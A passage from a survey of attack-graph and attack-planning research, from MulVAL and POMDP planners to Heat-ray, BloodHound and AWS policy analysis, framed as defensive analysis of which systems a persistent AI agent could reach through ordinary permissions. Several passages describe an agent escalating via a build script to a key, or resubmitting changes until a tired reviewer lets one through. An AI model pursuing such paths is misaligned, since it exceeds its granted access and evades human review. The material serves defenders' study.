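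Each of those 34 machines had a weakness that Nexpose had failed to report. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing weaknesses by hand, MulVAL predicted only seven more of the successful attacks. It missed the other 27 because it treated an intruder who broke into a machine over the network as having only an ordinary user's privileges, although the weaknesses the attackers used gave them full control. The rules published in 2005 were more precise and gave an intruder the same privileges as the program with the weakness.

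After the researchers corrected both errors, MulVAL predicted either all 40 successful attacks or all but one; the paper reports both figures. So the method of linking steps worked once it had the right facts and effects. But the researchers knew which facts to add only because the attackers had already used them.

Sommestad and Sandström also tried counting any level of access as a positive prediction. With the missing weaknesses added, MulVAL then identified all 40 machines, but it also marked most of the others as possible targets. A warning about nearly every machine would do little to help an administrator choose what to fix.

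The test was partly unrealistic, because some machines had gone a decade without updates and the attackers didn't include malware writers or disgruntled employees. Sommestad and Sandström argue that old, well-known weaknesses should have made the scanner's job easier. The attackers were also limited to public tools, which suited a model of publicly known weaknesses. These are reasonable replies, but the test was still a single exercise with two teams, one scanner and one attack-graph tool.

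Sommestad and Sandström expect the results to apply to similar tools, including NetSPA. That seems right for missed weaknesses, since NetSPA also relies on scanners. The error about privileges may be specific to MulVAL, because NetSPA has a separate category for weaknesses that give full control over the network.

### How much scanners miss

Nexpose's failure was not unusual. In *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011) tested seven popular scanners on a network of 28 machines. Security researchers and professionals had set up the network with various operating systems and weaknesses. Sommestad and Sandström cite the study as finding that scanners detect only about half of the weaknesses in a network.

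The scanners did well enough to be useful when they had login details for the machines they checked, but they still missed some weaknesses. They were more accurate on Windows than on Linux. Holm and colleagues recommend combining the scans with manual work. Based on the same study, Sommestad and Sandström doubt MulVAL would have done much better with Nessus, the scanner MulVAL's developers recommend.

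Results can also vary when the same scanner runs more than once. A student thesis, *Evaluation of two vulnerability scanners accuracy and consistency in a cyber range*, checked reports from Nexpose and another scanner, OpenVAS, against what was on a set of virtual computers. It also measured how similar the reports from repeated scans were. Neither scanner was both accurate and consistent.

Even a perfect scan goes out of date. Kotenko and Chechulin (2014), in *Fast Network Attack Modeling and Security Evaluation based on Attack Graphs*, point out that a network's machines, software and connections keep changing and people keep discovering new weaknesses. Their system updates the affected parts of the graph after each change instead of starting again. It can also give a rough answer from a simple model while it works on a more detailed one. The simplest model ignores connections and treats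 a network as insecure if any machine has a serious weakness, even if no intruder could reach that machine. The most detailed model includes every machine and connection, but takes much longer to analyse.

The lack of testing extends well beyond attack graphs. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) reviewed attempts to measure security between 1981 and 2008, classified them partly by how researchers had validated their methods, and found that the validity of most methods was still "strikingly unclear". The review covers many kinds of security measurement, so it doesn't show how many attack-graph models had been tested. But Sommestad and Sandström found no earlier realistic test, which suggests that attack graphs were no exception.

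### Wrong inventories and slow programs

An inventory is the list of machines, weaknesses, connections and permissions from which a program builds its graph. An incomplete inventory is usually a more serious problem than a slow program, because the user may have no sign that the graph is wrong, and a faster program wouldn't correct it. When a program is slow, the user knows the graph isn't finished and can use a faster computer or analyse a smaller part of the network.

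Small gaps in the inventory can also remove a large share of the paths. If a path depends on three weaknesses and a scanner has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, the full path will appear in the graph only one time in eight. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a scanner that misses a weakness on one machine may miss it on others too. In the Swedish exercise, the attackers took over 24 machines, more than half of their total, through a single weakness that Nexpose hadn't reported.

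NetSPA's simulations avoided this problem because the researchers put simulated data directly into its database, without running a scanner. This was a sensible way to measure speed, and it let them check the program against networks whose details they knew. But the simulations can't show how accurate NetSPA would be on a network where nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses.

Scanner errors might matter less for a graph of an AI agent's permissions. Sommestad and Sandström considered the files describing the network's layout and users reliable, and most of an agent's permissions should also be on record. For example, an administrator could look up the settings that the build-script path depends on. But the analyst would still have to describe each permission's effect correctly. If the analyst recorded that editing the script changes the finished program, but not that it also lets the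 agent direct the build service, the graph would contain much the same kind of error as MulVAL's handling of privileges.

### Choosing repairs with an incomplete graph

An incomplete graph can still help people decide what to repair first. Janse van Rensburg (2018), in *Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks*, writes that defenders could easily pick out the most critical weaknesses if they had an accurate, current and sufficiently detailed model. NetSPA's field trials suggest that a less accurate model can also help. Some of the reported weaknesses did not exist, but people had fewer than ten machines to examine and could discover this by hand. They also found real mistakes, which were worth correcting even if the scanners had missed others.

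The firewall settings probably helped NetSPA a great deal. It read them directly from configuration files and worked out which machines an outsider could reach, so it could set aside most of the scanners' warnings. But it would not have listed a machine exposed to the internet if the scanners had missed all of that machine's weaknesses.

An administrator who had used MulVAL's predictions of full control in the Swedish study to decide which machines to protect would have listed 80 machines and missed 34 of the 40 that the attackers took over. Sommestad and Sandström suggest that ranking the paths, for example by probability of success, might make the results more accurate and easier to use. They also advise researchers to lower their expectations of attack graphs as a practical tool, at least until scanners improve.

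Missing paths can also change which repair looks best. If the build-script company's graph left out the path through the template, removing the agent's right to edit the script would look as effective as moving the key. An administrator might choose to remove that right because it seems simpler, which would leave the template path open.

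## Planning experiments with full and partial knowledge

A company that has blocked the path through its build script may still want to know what an intruder would try next. An attack planner can suggest an answer, but it needs a goal, a list of possible steps, and a description of what the intruder knows. Early planners assumed the intruder knew the whole system. Later ones made the intruder learn about the system during the attack, which is more realistic but takes much more computation.

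The difference matters even for the four steps in the build-script example. A planner with full knowledge is given the fact that the build service can read the key, so it returns the four steps immediately. An AI agent that had just started work at the company might not know that the key exists. It might look at the service's settings first, and edit the script only if it found something useful there. A plan for that agent needs branches, because the right second step depends on what the agent finds in the first.

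### Insiders

*Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) introduced the problem to planning researchers. In classical planning, the planner has a complete description of the starting situation, and the outcome of every action is certain. Boddy and colleagues used it to generate long sequences of attacks on a simple but realistic web-based document control system. In a companion paper, *Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning* (Harp, Gohde and colleagues, 2005), the same team reported that they could produce attack graphs for a system of this kind in five seconds or less, about ten times faster than earlier automated methods.

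The attackers in this work are insiders, and some of their steps are physical, such as looking over another person's shoulder. A planner represents such a step like any other, with conditions (the two people are in the same room) and an effect (the insider has learned something). The organisers of the 2008 International Planning Competition adopted the problem as one of their test cases.

An AI agent resembles an insider more than an outside hacker because it starts with an account, some permissions and a reason to use the system. It may find a password that someone left in a shared document, much as an insider might learn one by looking over a colleague's shoulder.

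### Core Security's planner

The planner that Core Security sells models an outside attacker. In *Attack Planning in the Real World*, Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) describe how they connected it to the company's penetration-testing tool, work they first presented in 2010. The planner takes facts about the network from the tool's records and possible steps from its library of attacks. In March 2010 the library contained about 700 attacks, of which the planner used almost 300. Many of these work on several operating systems and need a separate entry for each, so the planner had about 1,800 actions to choose from. It looks for the plan that takes the least time to carry out. The tool can then run that plan on the network to test whether the path works.

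The researchers measured the planner's speed mostly on simulated networks, made up of Windows and Linux desktops and servers:

- It planned an attack on a network of 480 machines in 25 seconds, using less than 4 GB of memory.
- It found plans that passed through 20 captured machines in a row. These had more than 60 steps, and needed no more memory than short plans did.
- When the goal was to capture 100 machines in a network of 200, it took less than six seconds.

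These measurements cover time and memory. The paper doesn't report how often the plans worked, though Lucangeli Obes and colleagues note that some attacks fail even when their code is well tested.

Hoffmann lists five assumptions that make the planner fast. The intruder knows which machines can connect to each other and knows every machine's configuration (its operating system, software and settings). Attacks don't change the connections or the configurations. The intruder never loses a captured machine, and every attack is a move from a captured machine to a new one.

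The assumption about configurations is the least realistic. An outside attacker would not know them, and Core Security's tool doesn't fully know them either, because individual users maintain their own machines. The tool scans the network first and gives the planner the configuration that seems most plausible. If that guess is wrong, the plan may fail, and the planner may miss a path that is actually open.

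Lucangeli Obes and colleagues say they don't need to assume that an intruder never loses anything, because the planning software can handle losses. Hoffmann still classifies the published model as one without losses, since none of its attacks causes one. A company could add attacks that cause losses, and the software wouldn't need to change.

### Beliefs, observations and giving up

Sarraute and Buffet then worked with Hoffmann on a model in which the intruder doesn't know the configurations. *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (2013, first presented in 2011) treats an attack as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a model of choosing actions when the true situation is uncertain and has to be inferred from observations. The intruder has a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible configuration. Every action returns an observation that changes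 the belief.

The researchers assume that an action always gives the same result on the same configuration, which makes the update simple. The intruder rules out every configuration that doesn't fit the observation, then divides each remaining probability by the sum of the remaining probabilities. Suppose a machine has eight possible configurations, each with a probability of 1/8. If a scan rules out four, the other four rise to 1/4 each. A failed attack can also rule out configurations. If the intruder instead tries an attack that works on only one of the eight, and it fails, the other seven rise to 1/7 each.

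Scans take time and may give the intruder away. The earlier commercial method ran every scan before planning began. A POMDP solver, the program that works out the best choices, includes a scan only if the result is worth the time and risk. In one of the paper's examples, the intruder skips a scan for the operating system because one system is much more common and, given the time and risk of scanning, it is better to try an attack on that system directly.

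*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013; first presented in 2012) gives an example in which the intruder gives up. The intruder can try two attacks on a machine, but both fail if a certain protection is switched on. Capturing the machine earns 100 points, and each action deducts 10. At first, the second attack has about a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points and it is worth trying. But if the first attack fails, the protection is probably on. The second attack's chance of success then falls to about 5% and its expected value to −5 points, so the intruder does better to stop.

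The decision to stop depends heavily on how many points the intruder loses with each attempt. If each action took away 2 points instead of 10, the second attack would still be worth 3 points at a 5% chance of success, and the intruder would carry on. An AI agent may well lose little by each attempt, because it can work through the night and doesn't get bored. If an analyst assumes that an agent will give up where a person would, the analysis could leave out paths that the agent would try.

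### Networks too large to solve

This model becomes unmanageable quickly as machines are added, because the belief has to cover every combination of their configurations. In the example with two attacks and one protection, one machine has 19 possible states. Six such machines have 19⁶ combinations, or about 47 million. Real machines have many more possible configurations.

The 2011 experiments used machines simplified to three states each. Eight machines still produced 6,562 states and a 71 MB file, and the solver ran out of memory while reading it. Running time also depended on the time since the last penetration test. It was short soon after a test, when little could have changed. It rose as more software updates became possible, then fell again once most programs had probably reached their latest version.

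For the 2012 paper, the researchers divided the problem into smaller ones, using POMDPs only for attacks on single machines. The method has four levels:

1. It splits the network into parts that an intruder can enter only through one particular group of machines.
2. Within each part, it compares the possible routes from group to group.
3. Within each group, it chooses which machine to attack first.
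4. It solves a POMDP for each attack on a machine.

The program starts with the parts of the network furthest from the intruder and works back toward the intruder. It adds the value of whatever lies behind a group of machines to the value of capturing that group, so a machine with no value of its own is still worth capturing if it leads somewhere important.

Sarraute and colleagues compared this method with a single POMDP for the whole network, on networks of up to six machines. The divided method's attacks were worth 1.96% less on average and 14.1% less in the worst case. With about 100 machines and 100 attacks, it always finished within 37 seconds. Hoffmann's later statement that the single POMDP had been infeasible for more than one machine is too strong for these experiments, but a limit of six simplified machines is little better in practice.

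A harder problem is where to get the starting probabilities. Sarraute and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge at the last penetration test, then estimated how likely each program was to have been updated since. They call this approach reasonable but not realistic. In 2015, Hoffmann still considered the question "wide open".

### Possibilities without probabilities

*Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2018) models the intruder's uncertainty without probabilities. The intruder knows only a set of possible configurations, and each observation rules some of them out. The planner returns a tree with a branch for each possible observation.

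Without probabilities or costs, the planner can't calculate when an attack stops being worthwhile, so the modelled intruder gives up only when the goal is unreachable in every configuration that is still possible. Attacks in the model never change the configuration, so a dead end means the goal was unreachable from the start. An AI agent whose failed attempts could lock its account could instead create a dead end by trying the wrong thing first.

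Shmaryahu and colleagues tested the planner on scans of two organisations' networks. They kept only machines on which the scanner had reported serious weaknesses, and added false possibilities to represent what an intruder wouldn't know. The planner took 116 seconds for a network of 35 machines and 3,270 seconds for one of 95. An earlier workshop paper, *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, describes the test on the smaller network in more detail. When the modelled intruder probed a machine, the planner followed only the branch that matched the machine's real configuration, so the 116 seconds don't include planning for the other possible configurations.

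The researchers also compared their planner with a POMDP solver on tiny networks sampled from the same data. A higher expected reward means a better attack.

| Machines | Programs | Weaknesses | POMDP: seconds | POMDP: expected reward | Contingent: seconds | Contingent: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 291 | 0.009 | 256 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3,349 | 139 | 0.19 | 115 |
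| 3 | 5 | 7 | No result | No result | 0.3 | 104 |

On the second network, the contingent planner was more than 17,000 times faster but earned about 18% less reward, partly because it ignores costs and probabilities when it chooses actions. The rewards are partly guesswork, and Shmaryahu and colleagues call them the weakest part of their modelling.

### Hoffmann's classification

Hoffmann sorts planning models by what the intruder is uncertain about and how much the steps can affect one another. The table shows where the published models fit as of 2015. It includes a model by Durkota and Lisý, who gave each step in an attack graph a cost and a chance of failure.

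| The intruder is uncertain about | Each step is a move between machines | Steps can need several things, and nothing is lost | Steps can also cause losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Core Security's planner | Monotonic attack graphs | The insider model |
| Whether a step will work | Hoffmann's proposal | Durkota and Lisý's model | None |
| The configuration | Hoffmann's proposal | None | The 2012 POMDP, in which attacks can crash machines |

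The build-script example belongs in the middle column because directing the build service requires both control of the script and a service that runs it. A model of moves between machines would need awkward additions to represent these two requirements together.

The computation generally gets harder towards the bottom and the right of the table. Hoffmann sees the middle row as a promising compromise, partly because Core Security already had the necessary numbers. It had recorded how often each attack worked on machines that looked alike in a scan, but had merged this success rate with the running time into a single cost.

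Hoffmann calls the simplest model in the middle row the Canadian Hacker Problem, after a puzzle in which a traveller crosses a map without knowing which roads snow has blocked. The hacker's problem is easier in one respect, because a traveller who finds a road blocked may have to drive back, while the hacker still controls every machine captured so far and can continue from any of them.

*Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2013), a doctoral thesis completed in 2012, describes a planner that also gives each attack its own probability of success. It could plan for networks of up to 1,000 machines. But it treats the attacks as independent, so one attack's failure doesn't make another less likely to succeed, whereas it did in the case with the shared protection.

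### Trying the same step again

Giving each step a probability of success can also make repeating an attack look much more effective than it is. Suppose an attack works on 30% of the machines that look alike in a scan, and a planner therefore gives it a 0.3 chance of success. If attempts on the same machine were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. But if the attack works only on certain configurations, and the machine's configuration doesn't change, every attempt will have the same result as the first, so the chance of at least one success in ten is still 0.3.

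| Attempts | Chance of success if each attempt is independent | Chance of success if a fixed configuration decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 30% |

Under the independent model, an intruder with unlimited attempts eventually gets into every machine, including those where the attack can't work. Hoffmann fixes this by allowing each attack only once per target. The POMDP doesn't need this rule, because a failed attack rules out every configuration on which it would have worked, so a second attempt has no chance of success. Hoffmann acknowledges that a few attacks do depend on temporary conditions, such as which programs are running.

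The distinction matters for an AI agent that keeps trying. If the invented company's system refuses every script change that lacks a manager's signature, the agent gains nothing by submitting the same change ten times. If a tired reviewer misses 30% of bad changes and judges each submission afresh, ten submissions will almost certainly get one through. Limiting the number of attempts would therefore help a great deal in the second case but little in the first. The agent's own mistakes can also introduce chance. An agent that sometimes fails at a step it is able to perform will do better with more attempts, even if the company's system stays the same.

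Trying different routes doesn't always help. If an agent tries ten routes, each with an independent 30% chance of success, it has a 97% chance that at least one works. But if a single setting blocks either all ten or none of them, the chance stays at 30% however many it tries. An analyst who wants to know what a persistent agent could reach should therefore record why each step might fail, as well as how often. An agent that fails today may also succeed next month if someone has changed the setting.

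### Choosing repairs with a planner

Planners can also help a defender choose repairs. In *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*, by Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2019), the defender acts first and the attacker responds. The work first appeared in 2017 as *Simulated Penetration Testing and Mitigation Analysis*, by Backes and colleagues. The program applies a set of repairs to the model, plans the best attack on the repaired network, and records that attack's chance of success. It returns every set of repairs that no other set beats on both cost and protection. For example, it discards a set that costs 4 units and reduces the attacker's chance to 20% if another costs 3 units and reduces it to 10%.

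To save time, the program rates each repaired network by the single sequence of steps most likely to succeed, but a real attacker could change course after a failure. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways into a machine, each with a 50% chance of working. The best single sequence succeeds half the time, but an attacker who tries the second way after the first fails will succeed 75% of the time. The program can therefore overestimate how safe a repaired network is. Speicher and colleagues accept this because planning for every possible failure had proved feasible only for networks of up to about 25 machines.

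Speicher and colleagues tested the program on artificial networks with an average of five weaknesses and five possible repairs per machine. It solved more than half of the cases within 30 minutes for networks of up to 800 machines. At one setting of the defender's budget, the best repairs reduced the attacker's chance of success to zero in almost half of the solved cases. That result applies only to the attacks in the model. When the researchers build a model from a scan of a real network, for instance, they leave out all weaknesses that require local access to a machine, although an intruder who had already captured the machine might use them.

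### Routes a real intruder might not find

Shmaryahu and colleagues object that planners with full knowledge model an attacker who knows too much. Such planners may lead defenders to fix a weakness that real attackers are unlikely to find. Suppose a network has 50 machines that look identical from outside, only one of which has a weakness. The planner attacks that machine first. An intruder who tries them in random order needs 25.5 attempts on average, and may set off an alarm long before finding the weak one.

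This is a serious problem for someone deciding what to repair first. Hoffmann says that inaccurate hints waste security officers' time, and that Core Security's staff wanted a tool that would show the attacks a real attacker would try. A plan that looks easy but depends on knowledge nobody outside the company has could push a more likely attack down the list.

The objection is weaker when the question is what an AI agent *could* reach. Any successful attack is a sequence of steps whose conditions held at the time, so a planner with the right steps and the true configuration could have found it too. Assuming full knowledge can therefore add paths that the agent would never discover, but it can't remove any that the agent would discover. An agent may also know more than an outsider does. If developers give it the company's code and documentation for its work, it may already have most of the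 knowledge the planner assumes.

### When a planner finds no path

Suppose a planner searches for a path from the agent to the invented company's payroll system and returns nothing. If it searched every possibility, the model contains no path, but if it ran out of time or memory, it may have missed one. A POMDP solver may also stop because the penalties for trying the remaining attacks outweigh the expected rewards, even though one of those attacks might have worked.

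Even a complete search covers only the recorded steps and configurations. Core Security's planner works from one plausible configuration, so it can miss a path that exists in the next most plausible one. The contingent planner covers many configurations, but in the tests on real networks, all the weaknesses it used came from a scanner, and scanners miss many. More realistic assumptions about the intruder's knowledge don't correct either error. They can even make a network look safer than it is, because a less informed intruder finds fewer paths.

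An analyst can make the model deliberately permit too much, for example by assuming that an agent controls any program whose input it can change. If the planner still finds no path to payroll under enough such assumptions, that is much stronger evidence that the agent can't get there, though the analyst will also get many false alarms. Hoffmann doubts that anyone could prove a large modern network safe this way. A handful of permissions around a single agent is a much smaller problem, but someone would still have to show that the assumptions cover everything the agent can do.

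Later researchers have also used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to attack by trial and error in a simulated network. The program doesn't need a written list of each step's conditions and effects, but whoever builds the simulator has to supply them in some form. If the simulated build service never writes its key to a log, the program can't learn to look for it there.

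## Graphs of permissions in working organisations

The path from the build script to the customer records requires only ordinary permissions, not a software flaw. Researchers who collected the permissions of real organisations found many such paths without needing vulnerability scanners.

### How ordinary permissions connect

Suppose the invented company employs an administrator named Maria, who belongs to a group called Server Support. The group has full control of every server because whoever is on duty may have to repair one. Maria logs in to a meeting-room computer to install a printer. The company probably considers this computer one of its least important machines, but while she is logged in, anyone who controls it can act as Maria and use her group's rights to take over the servers.

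In a graph of these permissions, an arrow from one thing to another means that whoever controls the first can also control or act as the second. Four common arrangements produce most of the arrows:

| Arrangement | Arrow | Why organisations want it |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | From a person to a group | Administrators can set permissions once for many people |
| Delegated administration | From a person or group to the computers or accounts they manage | A central team can't do every repair itself |
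| Stored login | From a computer to each person logged in to it | People don't have to retype a password for every request |
| Cloud role | From a person or program to a role, which is a set of permissions they can take on temporarily | Programs can do a job without having a permanent password |

Most of these arrows require only one thing at their starting point, so a program can find everything within reach by following them. The path in Maria's company has four arrows, which lead from the computer to Maria, then to the group, then to a server, and then to whoever is logged in there.

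### Heat-ray

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, built a graph of permissions for one large, unnamed organisation. The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 and included 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups. About 4.5 million arrows connected them, of which 3.7 million represented group memberships. The graph contained only logins, memberships and administrators' rights, with no software weaknesses.

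The researchers studied what they call an identity snowball attack, in which an intruder takes over one machine, uses the accounts logged in there to take over others, and repeats the process on each new machine. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login during the period. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines. The researchers did not publish how many more, for confidentiality reasons.

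That result assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder can wait for them. Dunagan and colleagues also tested assumptions that strongly favour the defenders: no login ever recurs, and the computer destroys the stored login at once. An intruder starting from the median machine in a sample of 100 could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

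The program written to repair the problem is also called Heat-ray. It looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces, and proposes 900 changes at a time. An administrator marks some proposals as acceptable and others as impractical. The program learns from these answers which other changes the administrator would probably accept, then makes new proposals.

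| Stage | Machines, out of 1,000 sampled, that lead to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| Before any changes | 981 |
| After one round | 453 |
| After ten rounds | 41 |

The first round needed only 78 changes. Nine removed administrator rights from very large groups, and 69 made automated scripts that had been logging in to many machines with powerful accounts safer. Most of the later changes stopped powerful accounts from logging in where they didn't need to. Dunagan and colleagues report 1,745 accepted changes in total, although their counts for the separate rounds add up to 2,217. The ten rounds took less than three hours, most of it spent reading the proposals.

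Simple rules did much worse. Removing administrators' rights from the groups that combined many members with many machines left more than 500 of the 1,000 sampled machines as dangerous starting points. Allowing each of the most powerful accounts to log in to only one machine left more than 770, and applying both rules together left more than 240. Rules of this kind treat each group or account separately, so they can't identify which ones connect large parts of the graph.

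The figures after each round are calculations on the graph, and nobody tested them by attacking the network. The researchers also decided themselves which proposals were acceptable, using guidelines they had worked out with the organisation's administrators, who might have refused some of the changes.

Dunagan and colleagues blame the problem on "the aggregation of locally reasonable decisions". For example, an administrator might set up a computer for a presentation before anyone has chosen the presenter, so they give a large existing group full control of it. After the presentation, everyone forgets about the permission. The researchers expected to find the same problem in other large organisations, but measured only one because the data were so sensitive.

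An AI agent wouldn't necessarily have the reach of a snowball attack. The 98% figure applies to an intruder who has full control of a machine, including other people's logins stored on it. An agent running under a restricted account on the same machine usually can't use those logins. The figure becomes much more relevant if the agent's owners give it administrator rights for convenience.

### Active Directory and BloodHound

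Some of Heat-ray's data came from Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. In 2009, Heat-ray did much the same work as the 2014 paper that *AD Miner* (Besnard, 2024) identifies as the first academic paper on auditing Active Directory with graphs. These graphs became common later through BloodHound, a free tool that collects an organisation's permissions and shows the paths they create.

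According to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022), intruders before BloodHound explored networks using experience and rules of thumb, and hoped to find the most powerful account by chance. Both intruders and administrators now use the graphs, much as both staff and intruders at MIT ran Baldwin's program in the 1980s. Ngo's *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as standard industry practice.

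Organisations know about these paths but have not eliminated them. Ngo explains that organisations sort their accounts and computers into tiers, with the most powerful in Tier 0, and try to leave no path from a lower tier to a higher one. Everyday work then erodes this separation, for example when an administrator logs in to an ordinary computer, as Maria did, or gives one account permissions in several tiers.

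Ngo cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier 0. The figure is second-hand and comes from networks that someone chose to survey, so it is weak evidence about organisations in general. Ngo also cites a survey in which penetration testers gained full control of up to 82% of networks. This figure is even less useful here, because testers can exploit software flaws as well as permissions, and "up to" leaves the typical result unclear.

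Surveys by security companies also warrant some caution, because a company that sells protection against attack paths benefits if customers think the paths are widespread. SpecterOps (2025), the company behind BloodHound, more usefully reports that organisations using the graphs almost always concentrate on restricting access to their most powerful accounts.

Searching for paths to Tier 0 is a sensible place to start, but it could miss the build-script path. The agent in that example never becomes an administrator, so the search would find nothing unless the company had put the records in Tier 0. Dunagan and colleagues chose not to limit their analysis to a few valuable machines because they also considered it unacceptable for an intruder to capture thousands of ordinary desktops.

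### Roles in the cloud

Companies that rent storage and computing power from a cloud provider set permissions through the provider's identity system. *TAC* (2023) describes the graph these permissions form on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Users belong to groups, and both users and programs can take on roles, so a user or program can hold a permission indirectly through several of these links.

In 2019 an intruder followed such a path to obtain the records of more than 100 million customers of the American bank Capital One. As *TAC* reconstructs the breach, the intruder controlled a rented server whose role had permission to take on a second role that could read the stored data. The server was in much the same position as the build service in the invented company.

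Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, looked for such chains in the AWS permissions of a large financial institution. They used a model checker, as Sheyner and colleagues had done for networks, because AWS permissions don't fit the monotonic assumption. A single change can allow one action and forbid another, so a principal may have to give up one permission to gain another later.

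The institution had about 100 AWS accounts, which are containers for resources, each holding about 300 roles, policies and similar items on average. The security team asked 141 questions, each about whether any principal in one account could gain a certain kind of access to stored data or message queues. The program found at least one path for 99 of the questions.

About 60% of the paths had only one step, so the principal already had the access. Some of these principals were supposed to have it. Longer paths were rarer, and only two had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. For most targets, changing one policy document closed the majority of the paths.

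One finding came from a policy that someone had copied from one account to another without changing the account numbers inside it. A statement that forbade a role certain actions still referred to the role in the original account, so it had no effect on the role of the same name in the new one. A person checking the policy would have seen the prohibition and might well have assumed that it worked.

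The researchers also tested every detected path in a test environment, which most attack-graph studies do not do. The security team classified all the results as correct. But the permissions came from a system not yet in operation, and the security team chose the questions, so 99 out of 141 does not estimate how often a randomly chosen resource is exposed. Shevrin works for the bank Citi, whose security engineers supplied the data, and the study covers no other institution.

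The searches took little computing time. In tests on single accounts with hundreds of items, the program found planted paths of up to five steps in less than 40 seconds on an ordinary laptop. A search for a planted two-step path across 80 accounts took about six and a half minutes. In the security team's searches, the program stopped after ten steps, so longer paths may have existed for the 42 questions that returned no result.

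### Permissions that nobody uses

Many paths depend on permissions that nobody needs. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2022) compared the access that eight commercial organisations had granted to their cloud data with the access that people and programs had used. Each dataset covered one or more departments, with 13 to 150 users and 56 to 600 data stores.

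| Organisation | Users | Granted links | Used links | Granted links per used link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 112 | 4,025 | 2,789 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 150 | 11,517 | 3,095 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 13 | 1,969 | 513 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 57 | 37,854 | 7,153 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 4,115 | 757 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 32 | 16,791 | 1,192 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 39 | 28,880 | 1,602 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 72,272 | 2,418 | 29.9 |

Some rows have more granted links than possible pairs of users and stores, so a link must mean something narrower than "this user can open this store". The ratios are therefore more informative than the counts, but they vary too much for an average to be a useful guide to any one organisation. All three researchers also worked for Symmetry Systems, a security company, and the organisations studied were all willing to share their data with it.

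Kazdagli and colleagues attribute the excess permissions to how administrators group people. If one web developer needs a data store, the whole group of web developers usually gets access to it. People then change teams, new programs appear, and hardly anyone removes old permissions.

The study counts both people and programs as users, so it can't show whether service accounts hold more unused permissions than employees do. It also has no separate figures for AI agents. An agent that joins an existing group would, like any new member, get the group's excess permissions as well as the ones it needs.

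Removing unused permissions doesn't always help much. Kazdagli and colleagues wrote a program that regroups users to reduce unused permissions, then simulated an intruder who takes over one to three randomly chosen users. Regrouping reduced the number of stores the intruder could open by 86% to 88% in organisation 8, but by only 8% to 22% in organisation 1, because a few users there had access to so much.

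Such a clean-up would leave the whole build-script path in place. The agent edits the script every week, the build service runs it every day, and some builds need the key, so a report on unused permissions wouldn't list any permission on the path.

### How Zelkova answers questions about a policy

Amazon has a program, Zelkova, that determines what a policy allows. An AWS policy is a list of statements, each allowing or denying certain principals certain actions on certain resources. A request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Long policies are hard to check by eye because any denial can cancel part of any permission.

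Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Zelkova then gives the formula to SMT solvers, programs that either find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist.

Their example concerns the files of a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read every file in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. To find out whether X ever allows something that Y doesn't, Zelkova looks for a request that makes this formula true:

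X allows the request AND NOT (Y allows the request)

Policy Y denies access to files in the folder only to students who request the answers. Policy X also denies those requests, so X allows no request that Y denies, and X is at most as permissive as Y. When Zelkova swaps the two policies, it finds a request that Y allows and X denies, such as a stranger reading the class list. Y makes the folder public, which its author surely didn't intend.

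An analyst can check other limits in the same way, by writing each limit as a policy and testing whether the real policy ever allows more. The solver covers every possible request without listing them all, which would be impossible because there are 2¹²⁸ IPv6 addresses alone. Wildcards in policies, such as "every file whose name starts with *exam*", make the problem PSPACE-complete. But in practice Zelkova completed 99% of checks in less than 160 milliseconds, and by 2018 it ran many millions of times a day.

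The answer still depends on how someone has defined the question, such as what makes a store "public". *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) notes that Zelkova counts a policy as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a set number of internet addresses. A store open to slightly fewer addresses could avoid being counted as public under that condition.

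### From one policy to a list of who has access

Most customers don't know which questions to ask, so Amazon built IAM Access Analyzer, launched in December 2019. It uses Zelkova to list who has access, and the customer decides whether those people should have it. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, describes how the tool keeps the list short. It starts with the broadest possible description, "everyone", and divides this into narrower ones only where the policy treats people differently.

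The resulting list covers every request the policy allows, but can include some the policy denies. A customer who finds every entry acceptable can therefore accept the whole policy. The researchers tested the method on 165 of the more complicated policies in a random sample of 1,387. Each entry took less than half a second, except for one policy where the average was 2.3 seconds.

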